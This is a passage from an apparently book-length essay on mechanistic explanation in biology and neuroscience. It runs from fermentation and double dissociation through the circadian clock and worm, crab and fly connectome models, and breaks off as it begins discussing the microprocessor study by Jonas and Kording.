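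In the finished account, yeast uses two ATP to attach two phosphates to each glucose molecule, which then splits in half. Each half picks up one more phosphate from the surroundings and passes both of its phosphates to ADP. This yields four ATP in all, a net gain of two. A carrier molecule, NAD, takes hydrogen from a reaction in the middle of the pathway and delivers it to the last one, which makes alcohol. So the first reactions need ATP that later ones make, and the middle reaction needs NAD that the last one restores. Fermentation also needs ADP, which the cell produces whenever it uses ATP for other work, so that work helps set the rate of fermentation.

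The arrangement also explains Harden and Young's proportion, which no single enzyme's properties would explain. Fermenting one glucose molecule takes two phosphates from the solution and yields two carbon dioxide molecules and two spare ATP molecules. In yeast juice, no living cell uses the ATP, so its phosphates pass to a second glucose molecule and stay there. Each phosphate added therefore yields one extra carbon dioxide molecule, and the burst ends when the free phosphate runs out.

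Bechtel concludes that biochemists could not have derived the organisation from the chemistry of the separate reactions. They were in a similar position to the person with the bag of gates. Research on one enzyme at a time supplied most of the pieces, but Embden and Meyerhof found the arrangement by asking what the reactions had to achieve for the muscle and by proposing models that went beyond their data.

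### Speech: from one centre to interacting regions

The study of language in the brain followed the same path, as *Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) describes. In 1861 the French physician Paul Broca examined the brain of a man who had lost almost all speech but still seemed to understand what people told him. Broca found damage in the left frontal lobe and attributed articulate speech to that area. Many readers thought he had located language as a whole.

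In 1874 the German neurologist Carl Wernicke described patients with damage to the temporal lobe who spoke fluently but chose wrong words and understood little. If language had a single centre in the frontal lobe, this damage should have left it intact. Wernicke divided language into several tasks with different locations. He placed the sounds of words in the temporal lobe and the movements of speech in the frontal lobe, with a pathway between the two. He used this complex localisation to predict that damage to the pathway alone would leave a patient able to understand and to speak fluently, but prone to choosing the wrong words.

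For the integrated stage, Bechtel turns to the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who drew on experiments in which surgeons disturbed small areas of the brain with an electric current. Disturbing areas next to the motor cortex interfered with the movements of speech, while disturbing areas further in front or behind affected grammar and meaning. Deacon suggested that areas with similar effects are joined in loops and settle into a shared state before they pass information on, and that neighbouring areas settle faster than distant ones. The experiments support the claim that many areas take part in language and do different things, but the loops and their timing were Deacon's hypothesis.

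Biochemists could purify an enzyme, study it in a test tube and add it back to the juice. Neurologists couldn't do this with a piece of brain, so they had to infer what it did from what a patient could no longer do when it was damaged.

### What damage can show

A patient with damage to the temporal lobes may be bad at telling shapes apart by sight but still good at telling them apart by touch. This does not show that the temporal lobes are specifically visual, because both abilities may depend on them, with sight more easily impaired. In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber therefore called for evidence from a second patient with damage elsewhere who shows the opposite pattern. He called the combination a double dissociation.

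A well-known example concerns memory. After surgery on both temporal lobes, the patient HM could no longer form lasting memories of new events but could still repeat six digits. The patient KF, who had a head injury, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new pairs of words normally. The leading theory of the 1960s held that information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory. Davies explains in *Double Dissociation* that KF's case counted heavily against this theory, which implied that anyone with KF's impairment should also have trouble with long-term memory.

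If the test is defined carelessly, a single system can pass it. Suppose one system performs two tasks. As damage increases, performance on task II falls steadily, while performance on task I holds up at first and then collapses.

| Score out of 100 | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A, 30 per cent damage | 95 | 70 |
| Patient B, 80 per cent damage | 5 | 20 |

Patient A does better on task I than on task II, and patient B does the reverse, although they differ only in how much of a single system they have lost. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice proposed comparing the patients with each other on each task, instead of comparing each patient's own two scores. To pass this test, A must do better than B on one task and worse on the other. The patients in the table fail because A does better on both. As long as more damage never improves performance, patients who differ only in how much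 of a single resource they have lost cannot pass.

But damage can also differ in kind. In *Double Dissociation in Artifical Neural Networks*, Bullinaria and Chater (1993) trained a small network with 16 hidden units, the units between its inputs and outputs. The network had to copy a string of eight binary digits, but flip the last three if the first four were all the same. This gave 224 regular patterns and 32 exceptions. The researchers then removed single units and connections.

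| What they removed | Errors on regular patterns | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Another hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| One connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Another connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |

The two connections show a double dissociation that meets Shallice's stricter condition, even though nobody had built one part for the rule and another for the exceptions. According to Bullinaria and Chater, a few units in such a network may strongly affect the output without performing any identifiable function on their own. They still did not think the result discredited double dissociation in brains, since the effects were fairly weak, the network was so small that single units mattered, and it was unclear whether a large network would behave the same way.

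They also described the opposite problem, in which modules exist but random damage of any size would almost never reveal them. In a network of 400 units, where two modules of 100 units each are scattered among the rest, the loss of ten random units has about a one in twenty chance of leaving a particular module intact. If fifty units are lost, the chance is about one in five million. Brains may be better suited to the method, because neurons with a common function often lie close together and a local injury can destroy one group and spare another.

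Psychologists have used results of this kind to attack the search for components. Guy van Orden and colleagues argued that researchers who look for double dissociations assume a separate cause for each effect, whereas causes in the brain run in every direction. They also complained that the search for pure cases, patients with one deficit and no other, might never end. Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (reissued in 2022), attributed the apparent double dissociations in their single-mechanism network to chance. When many networks are damaged, their performance varies along a bell curve, and the dissociations lie in its tails. This is a particular worry for a field that often relies on single patients with striking results.

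Bechtel replied that networks can imitate double dissociations because different parts of them do different jobs. One of David Plaut's reading networks supports this. Removing 20 per cent of its feedforward connections mainly harmed the reading of abstract words, while removing 70 per cent of its feedback connections mainly harmed the reading of concrete ones. All the connections took part in reading both types of word, but the feedforward ones produced an initial estimate of a word's meaning and the feedback ones refined it. The network therefore had two components, but neither was dedicated to abstract or concrete words. Bechtel's reply fits Bullinaria and Chater's network less well, because the crucial units there had no identifiable job.

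Davies argues that double dissociation was never meant as a proof. It supports separate components when they are the best available explanation, and artificial networks have given researchers more explanations to compare. On this view, KF's case was important because it conflicted with a definite theory, not because it revealed the parts of memory. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, considers two tasks whose mechanisms overlap almost completely. The small parts they do not share may be enough to produce a double dissociation, which would reveal very little about the rest.

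### Strong connections and separate jobs

Van Orden and colleagues also claimed more broadly that the brain is so densely connected that it works only as a whole. Bechtel answered with a map of the macaque monkey's visual system that Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen published in 1991. It contains 32 areas and about 300 of the 992 possible one-way connections, or roughly 30 per cent, and most of the connected pairs are linked in both directions. Yet recordings from single cells indicate that some areas process colour and others shape or movement. Bechtel called this weak modularity. The components have separate tasks but constantly share information, unlike the sealed-off modules that the philosopher Jerry Fodor had described.

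The map weakens the argument that a system with many connections has no components, but it cannot establish near-decomposability. Simon's condition concerns how strongly areas affect each other, and the map records only which areas are connected. Recording a cell's activity shows what the cell responds to, which may not be what it contributes to seeing.

Bechtel's other example was an artificial system from 1991, in which three networks competed to handle each input and a fourth selected among them. The system had to report either what a letter was or where it was. During training, one network took over the first task and another the second. Bechtel stressed that nobody had engineered this division of labour. But the designers had engineered the separate networks, so the example shows that learning can assign tasks to existing parts, not that it can create them.

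The best-known example in this debate is the Watt governor, an eighteenth-century machine that keeps a steam engine running at a constant speed. The engine turns a spindle from which two weighted arms hang on hinges. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

In 1995 the philosopher Timothy van Gelder compared this device with an imaginary computer that measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. The computer has component tasks that it performs in turn. Van Gelder held that the governor has none. In his view, it is best described by equations, and minds may be more like governors than like computers. The equation for the angle θ of the arms is

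θ″ = Ω² cos θ sin θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r*θ′

where Ω is the speed of the spindle, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *l* is the length of the arms, *r* measures friction, and each prime mark stands for a rate of change over time. The angle depends on the speed at every moment. Since the angle also sets the valve, the speed depends on the angle at every moment, and neither comes first.

Bechtel replied that the governor has components with different jobs. The valve controls the steam, the flywheel turns at a certain speed, and the arms convert that speed into a position that the linkage can use. Anyone who explains why the governor needs arms has to mention this conversion. He conceded that the jobs do not match the steps of the computer program, and that a list of tasks drawn up in advance may be wrong for a machine or a brain.

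On this point Bechtel has the better argument, and van Gelder's own equation helps show why. If an engineer holds the spindle at a constant speed, the arms settle at the angle where cos θ = *g*/(*l*Ω²). For arms half a metre long, that is about 44 degrees at 50 turns per minute and 60 degrees at 60 turns. The engineer can then disconnect the linkage, set the valve by hand and measure how fast the engine runs. The engineer can therefore find each component's response separately, although the two are strongly coupled when the governor is working. Weak coupling makes a system easier to take apart, but the governor shows that an explanation from parts can succeed without it. According to Ylikoski, such an explanation does require that the functions of the components make sense in isolation.

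### Parts with equations: the circadian clock

When components interact continuously, knowing what each one does may not be enough to predict what they do together. *The compatibility of complex systems and reduction* (2001) argues that decomposition and localisation provide the foundation for a dynamical analysis and do not compete with it. Bechtel and Abrahamsen later used the name "dynamic mechanistic explanation" for accounts that first identify the parts and then use equations to work out how they behave over time. Their main example was the circadian clock, the daily rhythm that living cells generate. Bechtel and Richardson also discuss it in the introduction they added to the 2010 reissue of their book.

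In fruit flies, cells copy a gene called *period* into messenger RNA and use the RNA to make a protein. The protein moves into the nucleus, where it suppresses the gene. As the protein decays, the gene becomes active again. These steps alone don't explain a rhythm, because a loop of this kind can also settle down to constant levels, as a thermostat does.

A simplified model shows what makes the difference. It has three quantities: the RNA, the protein outside the nucleus and the protein inside it. Suppose that each decays at the same rate *k*, that the cell makes each type of protein in proportion to the quantity before it, and that a 1 per cent rise in the nuclear protein lowers the production of RNA by *g* per cent. Close to the steady state, a small disturbance changes as e<sup>λ*t*</sup>, where

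(λ + *k*)³ = −*gk*³.

The oscillating solutions have a real part of *k*(*g*<sup>1/3</sup>/2 − 1), so the oscillations die out if *g* is below 8. If *g* is above 8, they grow until something else in the cell limits them. At the threshold, one cycle takes 2π/(√3*k*), so a period of 24 hours requires each quantity to have a half-life of about 4.6 hours. If the loop had only two quantities, every disturbance would die out however large *g* was. With four quantities, the threshold would fall to 4.

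Two cells could therefore have the same parts and the same wiring diagram, yet only one would keep time, because *g*, which neither the parts list nor the diagram shows, is 9 in one and 7 in the other. No single component produces the rhythm. But every term in the equations refers to something a biologist has located and can change in an experiment, such as the amount of protein in the nucleus. Real clocks have more components than this model, and extra steps are one way for a loop to oscillate without such an extreme value of *g*.

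### Explanations without assigned tasks

The clock still has components with tasks. Silberstein and Chemero (2013), in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that some explanations in systems neuroscience involve neither decomposition nor localisation in any non-trivial sense. In their view, these two heuristics define mechanistic explanation, so its supporters must either stretch the definition or accept counterexamples.

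Graph theory, which represents a system as points joined by lines, offers one candidate for an explanation that does not identify working parts. If most regions of a brain connect only to their neighbours, a few long-distance connections considerably shorten the average route between regions, which may help to explain how quickly activity can spread. This explanation relies on the pattern of connections across the whole network and does not assign a task to any region. Many different sets of long-distance connections would have much the same effect.

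In *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* (2013), Arnon Levy and William Bechtel replied that a scientist can explain what a pattern of connections does while leaving out almost everything about the parts. They argued that this is still a mechanistic explanation because the pattern is the mechanism's organisation. They used small wiring patterns that recur in the gene networks of bacteria. In one of these, X switches on Y, and Z is on only while both X and Y are active. If Y takes ten minutes to build up, a five-minute burst of X has no effect on Z. A thirty-minute burst switches Z on after ten minutes, and Z goes off as soon as X does. The circuit ignores brief signals whether X, Y and Z are genes, neurons or electronic switches.

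This reply works for the small circuit, where X, Y and Z each have a definite role. It is less convincing for a network of thousands of points in which only an average matters. The explanation of such a network depends on how its components are organised but hardly on what each one does, which is close to what Silberstein and Chemero claim.

The sequel, *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, anticipates attempts to widen the definition. It argues that if mechanistic explanation no longer requires decomposition and localisation, the term could cover almost any causal explanation and become trivial. Others want to loosen the definition. Anderson, in *Beyond Componential Constitution in the Brain*, uses a type of retinal cell to argue that explaining a system by its component parts is too narrow a model to cover all good mechanistic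 explanations in neuroscience. Weiskopf (2020), in *Integrative modeling and the role of neural constraints*, accepts that mental abilities map onto overlapping and entangled brain networks, which often do not behave like textbook mechanisms. He concludes that psychological and neural models may not fit together part by part, but both may still describe something real.

### Which disagreements are about words?

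Much of this dispute is about the word "mechanistic". Silberstein and Chemero define it so that an explanation that assigns no tasks to parts is not mechanistic. Such an explanation may still be mechanistic under the minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if it describes how the organised activities of the parts produce the phenomenon. The two sides could therefore agree on every fact about a brain and still disagree about whether an explanation of it is mechanistic. The charge of triviality is too strong, because even the minimal definition excludes purely phenomenal models, such as the gas law, and explanations that only trace a system's causal history. But a wide definition gives researchers less guidance, because following it no longer means looking for a component that performs a particular task.

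Whether the parts of a system have stable jobs is a question of fact. Silberstein and Chemero's side cites contextuality, meaning that what a part does depends on what the rest of the system is doing. *Getting over Atomism* criticises the inference that decomposition fails because parts are sensitive to context, and the criticism seems right as far as it goes. A NAND gate's output depends on the gates that feed it, yet one short rule covers every case. The rule for a brain region could be longer and take the states of other regions as inputs.

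Decomposition would fail more seriously if no such rule existed. Suppose researchers record how a region responds during ten tasks and find a description that fits all ten. If it also predicts the response in an eleventh task, they can describe the region's job separately from the rest of the brain. If every new task needs a new description, they have no component to use in an explanation, however precisely they have measured the region. Results may well differ between parts of the brain, so neither side can settle the matter by studying definitions.

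Repeated failure can also mean that scientists have misidentified the phenomenon. Ylikoski cites a suggestion by Robert Cummins and colleagues that "the visual system" may be a collection of largely independent systems, most of which guide quick actions and do not help build a conscious picture of the scene. A researcher looking for each region's contribution to that picture would then keep failing, even though each region has a function.

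The building with equal couplings throughout has no useful parts, but its behaviour is still easy to predict. Ylikoski's view of systems with no separable parts is therefore too pessimistic as a general rule. Ylikoski doubts that we would know how to study such a system, and thinks we might be able to describe its behaviour without understanding why it occurs. The difficult cases are systems that have neither stable parts nor a simple summary of the whole. A researcher who has only tried to take a system apart cannot yet know whether it is one of them.

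## Have complete parts lists explained living nervous systems?

The biochemists who explained fermentation discovered its parts one by one, but modern biologists can sometimes list nearly all the parts of a system before they know how it works. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), Yuri Lazebnik questioned how useful such a list is. He studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. His field produced about 10,000 papers a year, yet he thought that researchers understood apoptosis less as the facts piled up. To find the flaw in their approach, he imagined biologists using their ordinary methods on a broken transistor radio, which a trained repairman can already fix. Other researchers later carried out a similar test on a microprocessor.

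### A catalogue of a radio

Lazebnik's biologists buy many identical working radios, sort the objects inside by shape, colour and number of legs, and then remove them one at a time. One researcher finds that removing a certain wire stops the music. The wire leads to a long extendable object, evidently the aerial, which becomes known as the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory finds radios that play without the aerial but need an object made of graphite. The two camps quarrel until someone discovers a switch that determines which of the two objects a radio uses. Both camps' results were correct, but each held for only one position of the switch.

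Eventually the biologists know every component, every connection and the effect of every removal, which is much more than the person with the bag of gates knows. They can repair a radio with one burnt-out component, because the burnt part looks different from its counterpart in a working radio. But an old radio, like a living cell, also has tunable components. If several are out of adjustment, every part looks normal and every connection is in place, so the biologists cannot tell from their catalogue what to change. Similarly, the two circadian clocks, only one of which kept time, had the same wiring but differently tuned components.

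Lazebnik blamed the language biologists use to describe their findings. Their diagrams put a favourite protein in the middle and join it to everything else with arrows without numbers. An engineer's circuit diagram uses standard symbols and gives the values that matter, such as how much charge a capacitor holds rather than what colour it is. Any engineer can read it, recognise familiar modules such as amplifiers, and calculate what the circuit will do. Lazebnik urged biologists to learn a similar formal, quantitative language. When some replied that they knew too little about cells to use one, he answered that a formal description would show them what to measure, just as a gap between calculated and measured rates had led biochemists to undiscovered enzymes.

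The answer is good, but somebody still has to measure the missing numbers. Besides their language, engineers have the advantage that other engineers built the radio from standard modules. A cell may have no such modules, or only unfamiliar ones. Lazebnik's own radio stayed broken, which he attributed partly to its missing circuit diagram.

### The worm's wiring and its signals

Neuroscientists have tested this kind of catalogue with connectomes, which are wiring diagrams of nervous systems. A connectome records which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses, the contacts where one neuron passes chemical signals to another. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, which are so consistent from worm to worm that biologists have named each one. John White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986, after years of tracing neurons through electron micrographs. The map still had a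 large gap in the nerve cord that runs along the belly. Some later researchers filled the gap by assuming that the neurons already traced were typical of the rest, an assumption that *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* calls unjustified.

Biologists have used the map to work out how particular circuits turn sensation into movement. But they cannot tell from the number of synapses how strong a connection is or how fast it acts, and often cannot tell whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues set out to measure these properties directly. They bred worms whose neurons fire in response to a pulse of light and glow when active. Every 30 seconds they activated one neuron and recorded the others. Using 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, two thirds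 of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

The results partly matched the map. Directly wired neurons were more likely to respond to each other than other neurons were, but many directly wired pairs passed an equally strict test for having no response. Signals can also travel by indirect routes, so the team simulated the whole network from its wiring and compared the predicted responses with the measured ones. The fit, *R*², was below zero, so the predictions did worse than guessing the average response for every pair. When the team let a computer choose the best strength and sign for every connection on the map, the fit improved but remained poor.

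Part of the reason is that neurons also communicate without direct connections. They release neuropeptides, small proteins that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. The neuron RID has few, weak connections, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it, but all three responded strongly. In mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally, the responses were weaker or absent. The researchers found 53 further pairs that seem to communicate only in this way. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) provides a separate map of these signals.

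The experiment was limited to immobilised worms, which even when free crawled at no more than a fifth of normal speed. The simulation also rested on assumptions about timing that may be wrong. But the finding about RID does not depend on the simulation, because RID has no direct connection to the three types of neuron that responded.

Randi and colleagues could predict the worm's spontaneous activity better from their atlas of measurements than from the wiring map, but this does not make the atlas a better explanation. Each entry gives the net effect of one neuron on another across all possible routes, so the atlas resembles a table of inputs and outputs, while the map shows possible routes without their effects. An account of the mechanism needs both, as well as the network's starting condition. In *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*,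 a 2025 simulation of the neurons that control crawling, the undisturbed network settles with its forward-movement neurons more active than its reversal neurons, so any stimulus acts on a network already biased toward forward movement.

### One circuit, many rhythms

The stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about thirty neurons that moves the stomach of crabs and lobsters, shows how much can vary while the wiring stays the same. Its best-known circuit produces the pyloric rhythm. A pacemaker group of three neurons fires first and inhibits the others. When the inhibition wears off, a neuron called LP fires, then a group called PY, and the cycle repeats. The ganglion also generates a slower rhythm for the gastric mill, the stomach's grinding teeth, as *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis* describes.

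One circuit can produce many rhythms because chemicals keep changing how readily its neurons fire and how strongly they affect one another, a process called neuromodulation. *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* lists the two sources of these chemicals: the blood and neurons elsewhere that send fibres into the ganglion. Experimenters can cut off the incoming fibres without changing the connections inside the ganglion. When they do, the pyloric rhythm slows and the relative timing of the three groups shifts, according to *Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal*.

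Different settings can also produce the same rhythm. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell pyloric circuit, varying the strengths of the synapses and the electrical properties of the cells. Widely different combinations produced almost indistinguishable rhythms. In a 2026 simulation, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, all the circuits fired in the same order with similar timing, yet seven of their 15 parameters spanned more than 94 per cent of the range the modellers allowed. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports two- to sixfold differences between real crabs in many of the quantities that matter.

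A toy case shows why this makes it hard to explain the whole from measurements of the parts. Suppose a neuron's output is its input strength multiplied by its excitability. One crab has a strength of 6 and an excitability of 2, and another has 2 and 6, so both outputs are 12. Averaging the two animals gives 4 and 4, which would produce an output of 16 that neither crab has. If a hormone adds 2 to the excitability, the first crab's output rises to 24 but the second's rises only to 16. Marder's crabs behave similarly. They all cope well with large changes in temperature or acidity, but extreme changes make the rhythm break down and expose the differences between the animals.

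The pyloric circuit is still one of the better-explained parts of any nervous system. Biologists can adequately explain its basic rhythm by describing the pacemaker and how it inhibits the other cells, without knowing any particular crab's settings. But this description of the circuit's organisation explains hardly anything about how a particular crab will respond to heat, which biologists can't predict without that crab's settings.

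### What the fly's wiring can predict

The best evidence for wiring diagrams comes from the fruit fly. Early models of the whole fly brain covered about 15 per cent of its neurons and had to infer the connections from the cells' shapes, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025). In 2024 a large consortium published the connectome of an adult female fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned this connectome into a working simulation with almost no adjustment in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*.

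Every neuron in this model follows the same rule. It adds up its inputs, slowly loses what it has added, and fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. The number of synapses sets the strength of each connection, and the predicted type of chemical transmitter determines whether the connection excites or inhibits. The researchers took the other values from earlier studies and tuned only the effect of a single synapse. After tuning, one signal at a synapse raises a resting neuron's voltage by at most 0.043 millivolts. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so a neuron fires only if about 160 excitatory synapses act on it at once, or if fewer signal repeatedly in quick succession.

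The team first activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched MN9, a neuron that helps to extend the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. MN9 fired in every simulation. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 simulations. They then used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis, and tested each type by activating it with light in living flies. Ten of the 11 types that they expected to cause extension did so, as did four of the other 95.

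The model made 101 correct predictions out of 106. But only 14 types had any effect, so someone who always predicted "no effect" would have been right 92 times. More impressively, the model found ten of the 14 with only one false alarm. Over all 164 predictions the team tested, 91 per cent were right, or 84 per cent excluding this screen.

Some predictions would have been hard to make by reading the connectome directly. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Despite the similar counts, only the first group activated this neuron in the model, and recordings from living flies showed the same result. The second group also excites three neurons that probably inhibit the grooming neuron. When the researchers silenced these three in the model, the second group activated the grooming neuron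 too.

The model was wrong about some inhibitory neurons because its neurons are silent until excited, and inhibition cannot reduce the firing of a silent neuron. It was also wrong about a cell called Usnea, which appears to use neuropeptides. Shiu and colleagues warn that the absolute firing rates are probably wrong, and later work supports this. MN9 fired about 91 times a second in one group's simulation of the 2024 connectome and about twice a second in another group's simulation of a different fly's connectome, although both used the same neuron parameters and rate of sugar input. Differences between the flies, the maps and the details of the simulations may all have contributed.

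Researchers can also infer unknown properties from what the system is for. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modeled 64 cell types in the fly's visual system. They fixed the wiring but left 734 numbers open, such as how fast each cell type responds. They then trained networks to detect motion in videos, without using any recordings from flies. The trained networks' typical prediction was right for all 32 cell types whose preference for light or dark was known from experiments. When the 734 numbers were random instead of trained, the networks still predicted light and dark preferences accurately, but their predictions about the direction of motion were poor. The task supplied information that the wiring lacked, much as the muscle's needs had guided Embden and Meyerhof.

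Even together, the wiring and the task did not fully determine how each cell would respond. Of 50 trained networks, some had a cell called T4c that responded to upward motion, as it does in flies. In others it responded to downward motion or to neither. The upward networks did best at the task, but their average error was less than half a per cent below that of the downward ones. Recording from T4c in a living fly is enough to choose between these groups, and the networks with the correct T4c response also had correct responses in two of its input cells.

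Lappalainen and colleagues think that sparse wiring makes it easier to predict neural activity from a wiring diagram. In artificial networks with a tenth of the possible connections, their method reproduced the activity of single units with a typical correlation of 0.85. With four fifths of the connections, the correlation fell to 0.38 unless the researchers also knew roughly how strong the connections were. This fits Simon's idea that a world is easier to describe when fewer of its parts interact.

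*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* comes closer to testing for near-decomposability. It treats the fly brain as a linear system and concludes that small, independent sets of neurons describe its activity best. As the two-room building showed, independence alone means little in a linear system. The small size of the sets is more significant. But real neurons have thresholds, so they are not linear, and only experiments that disturb the living brain can show whether these sets describe its actual activity.

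### Giving the wiring a body

Feeding and grooming responses need only a short chain of neurons, but walking to food takes many muscles and constant sensory feedback. By 2026 researchers had connectomes of both the brain and the nerve cord for one female and one male fly, and had begun to connect them to simulated bodies.

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) kept the parameters of the 2024 brain model and first tested 15 pathways with known functions. Seven worked as they do in flies. A pathway generally activated its target if it supplied at least 2 per cent of the target's synapses. Several of the others needed something that a connectome does not record. For instance, the neuron that triggers an escape jump drives the jump muscle's neuron mainly through a gap junction, a direct electrical link, and it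 worked once the researchers added one by hand. Some steering neurons turn a fly by reducing activity on one side, so they had no effect until background input gave the network activity to reduce.

In the simulated body, the fly reached 95 per cent of the odour sources in a set of mazes. When the researchers rewired the network at random, keeping each neuron's number of connections the same, the fly reached 18 per cent. Minnick and colleagues caution that this difference does not show that the wiring contains a circuit for navigation. A rule they wrote themselves compared the odour on the left and right and turned the fly. The network supplied one number, the valence, which determined whether and how strongly the fly turned towards the odour.

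Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the experiment to find out how much the rule contributed. The rebuilt fly scored lower than the original, but the pattern was similar:

| Sources reached, out of 32 | Valence from the network | Valence fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled network | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Lesion of the odour-learning centre | 2.7 | 24.8 |

With the rule switched off, the intact fly reached 1.9 sources, no more than a random walk did. The shuffled network had failed because it produced the wrong number, and anything that supplied the right number would have worked as well. A comparison with shuffled wiring therefore shows only that the wiring matters for whatever the network passes to the body.

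Muñoz Arias also tested what two connectomes could do with as little added to them as possible. In his models, sugar made the proboscis extend, and the legs resisted a push. With a simpler model of the neurons, the leg circuits also produced a rhythm. To see what feeding depended on, he shuffled the wiring in several ways. MN9 kept firing when he exchanged connections between neurons of the same type, but it nearly or completely stopped when he kept every connection and shuffled the synapse counts. For this behaviour, neuron types are therefore more useful parts than individual neurons, and a wiring diagram without connection strengths is not enough.

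Neither fly could stand, walk on six legs or fly stably without an engineered controller. Muñoz Arias suggests three possible reasons: synapse counts are poor measures of synaptic strength, the model lacks neuromodulation and most gap junctions, and the simulated body may differ from a real one. His experiments cannot distinguish among them. The failure shows that this description of the nervous system and body does not produce a fly's coordination, but that coordination could still come from the real nervous system.

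A simulated fly's walking proves little about its wiring if researchers trained part of the system to produce it. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them, and the result walked like a real fly. The preprint appeared two weeks after the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain (The Transmitter, *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*). In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined later online demonstrations and found that most did not complete the loop from sensation to movement.

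Comparing a connectome-based controller with other networks is more informative than showing only that it works. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a controller with the fly's wiring and found that it learned from fewer examples than controllers with other structures. This suggests that the wiring is useful for learning to move, but not that the trained controller works as a fly does. Comparing a model's internal activity with recordings from flies tests this more directly. A team at the Janelia research campus linked the connectome to each of a fly's 96 leg muscles and to thousands of sensory bristles. In *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, 许 (2026) reports from a neuroscience conference that when the simulated fly turned, some of its neurons showed activity like that of living flies making similar movements.

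Nobody can yet run these tests on a whole mammalian brain. The Transmitter describes a full mouse connectome as "on the horizon".

### What each list left out

| System | What the list contained | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | Components, connections, effects of removal | Settings of the tunable parts, position of the switch |
| Worm | Neurons and their connections | Strengths and signs, neuropeptide signals, starting activity |
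| Crab stomach circuit | Cells and synapses | Neuromodulation, each animal's own settings |
| Fly brain | Neurons, synapse counts, likely transmitters | Background activity, gap junctions, neuropeptides, differences between cells |
| Fly brain and nerve cord in a body | The same, plus the path to the muscles | Some or all of the above, an accurate body, an account of how the legs coordinate |

A connectome goes beyond a parts list by showing how neurons are arranged and most of their direct connections. It only partly describes a nervous system's organisation, though, because it gives little information about when and how strongly neurons influence each other. These missing details matter more for some behaviours than others. Models of feeding worked despite crude guesses about nearly all of them, perhaps because a few strong pathways carry the signal in one direction. Such guesses were not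 enough to model coordinated walking, in which the legs, the body and the senses keep affecting one another.

Filling in every gap would give researchers an accurate simulation, but they would still face Simon's problem of working out which of a fly's millions of connections matter for a given behaviour. Some might be content with the simulation alone, and *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) proposes that artificial intelligence will help to create a new, "functionally grounded" definition of understanding the brain. A simulation can also help with Simon's problem, as Shiu and colleagues showed with the grooming circuit. They silenced the responding neurons one at a time in their simulation and found only three, apart from the output neuron itself, whose loss cut the output neuron's activity by more than a fifth. Experiments on living flies had already identified those three.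 The simulation became part of an explanation when the researchers used it to find the few components that mattered and checked them against the animal.

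## What did neuroscience's methods reveal about a microprocessor?

When a wiring diagram fails to explain a worm or a fly, researchers can always blame missing data. Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by studying a computer chip whose every part, connection and signal they could examine. They applied some of neuroscience's standard methods to the chip and compared the results with what engineers already knew about it. They got the idea from Lazebnik's radio. They wanted a known system because, as Jonas explains in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, researchers need the right data to test a method of analysis, but they need a tested method to tell whether the data will be useful.

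### The chip and its games

The MOS 6502 is a processor from 1975 that ran the Apple I, and an almost identical version ran the Atari game console. A group called Visual6502 dissolved the casing of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and traced 3,510 transistors and the wires between them. The images did not show another 1,018 transistors of a simpler type, which the group inferred from the circuit layout. The group also built a simulator that computes the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, accurately enough to run the original games.

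Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of the chip and simulated ten seconds of each. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and nobody had yet reconstructed the hardware that reads the joystick.

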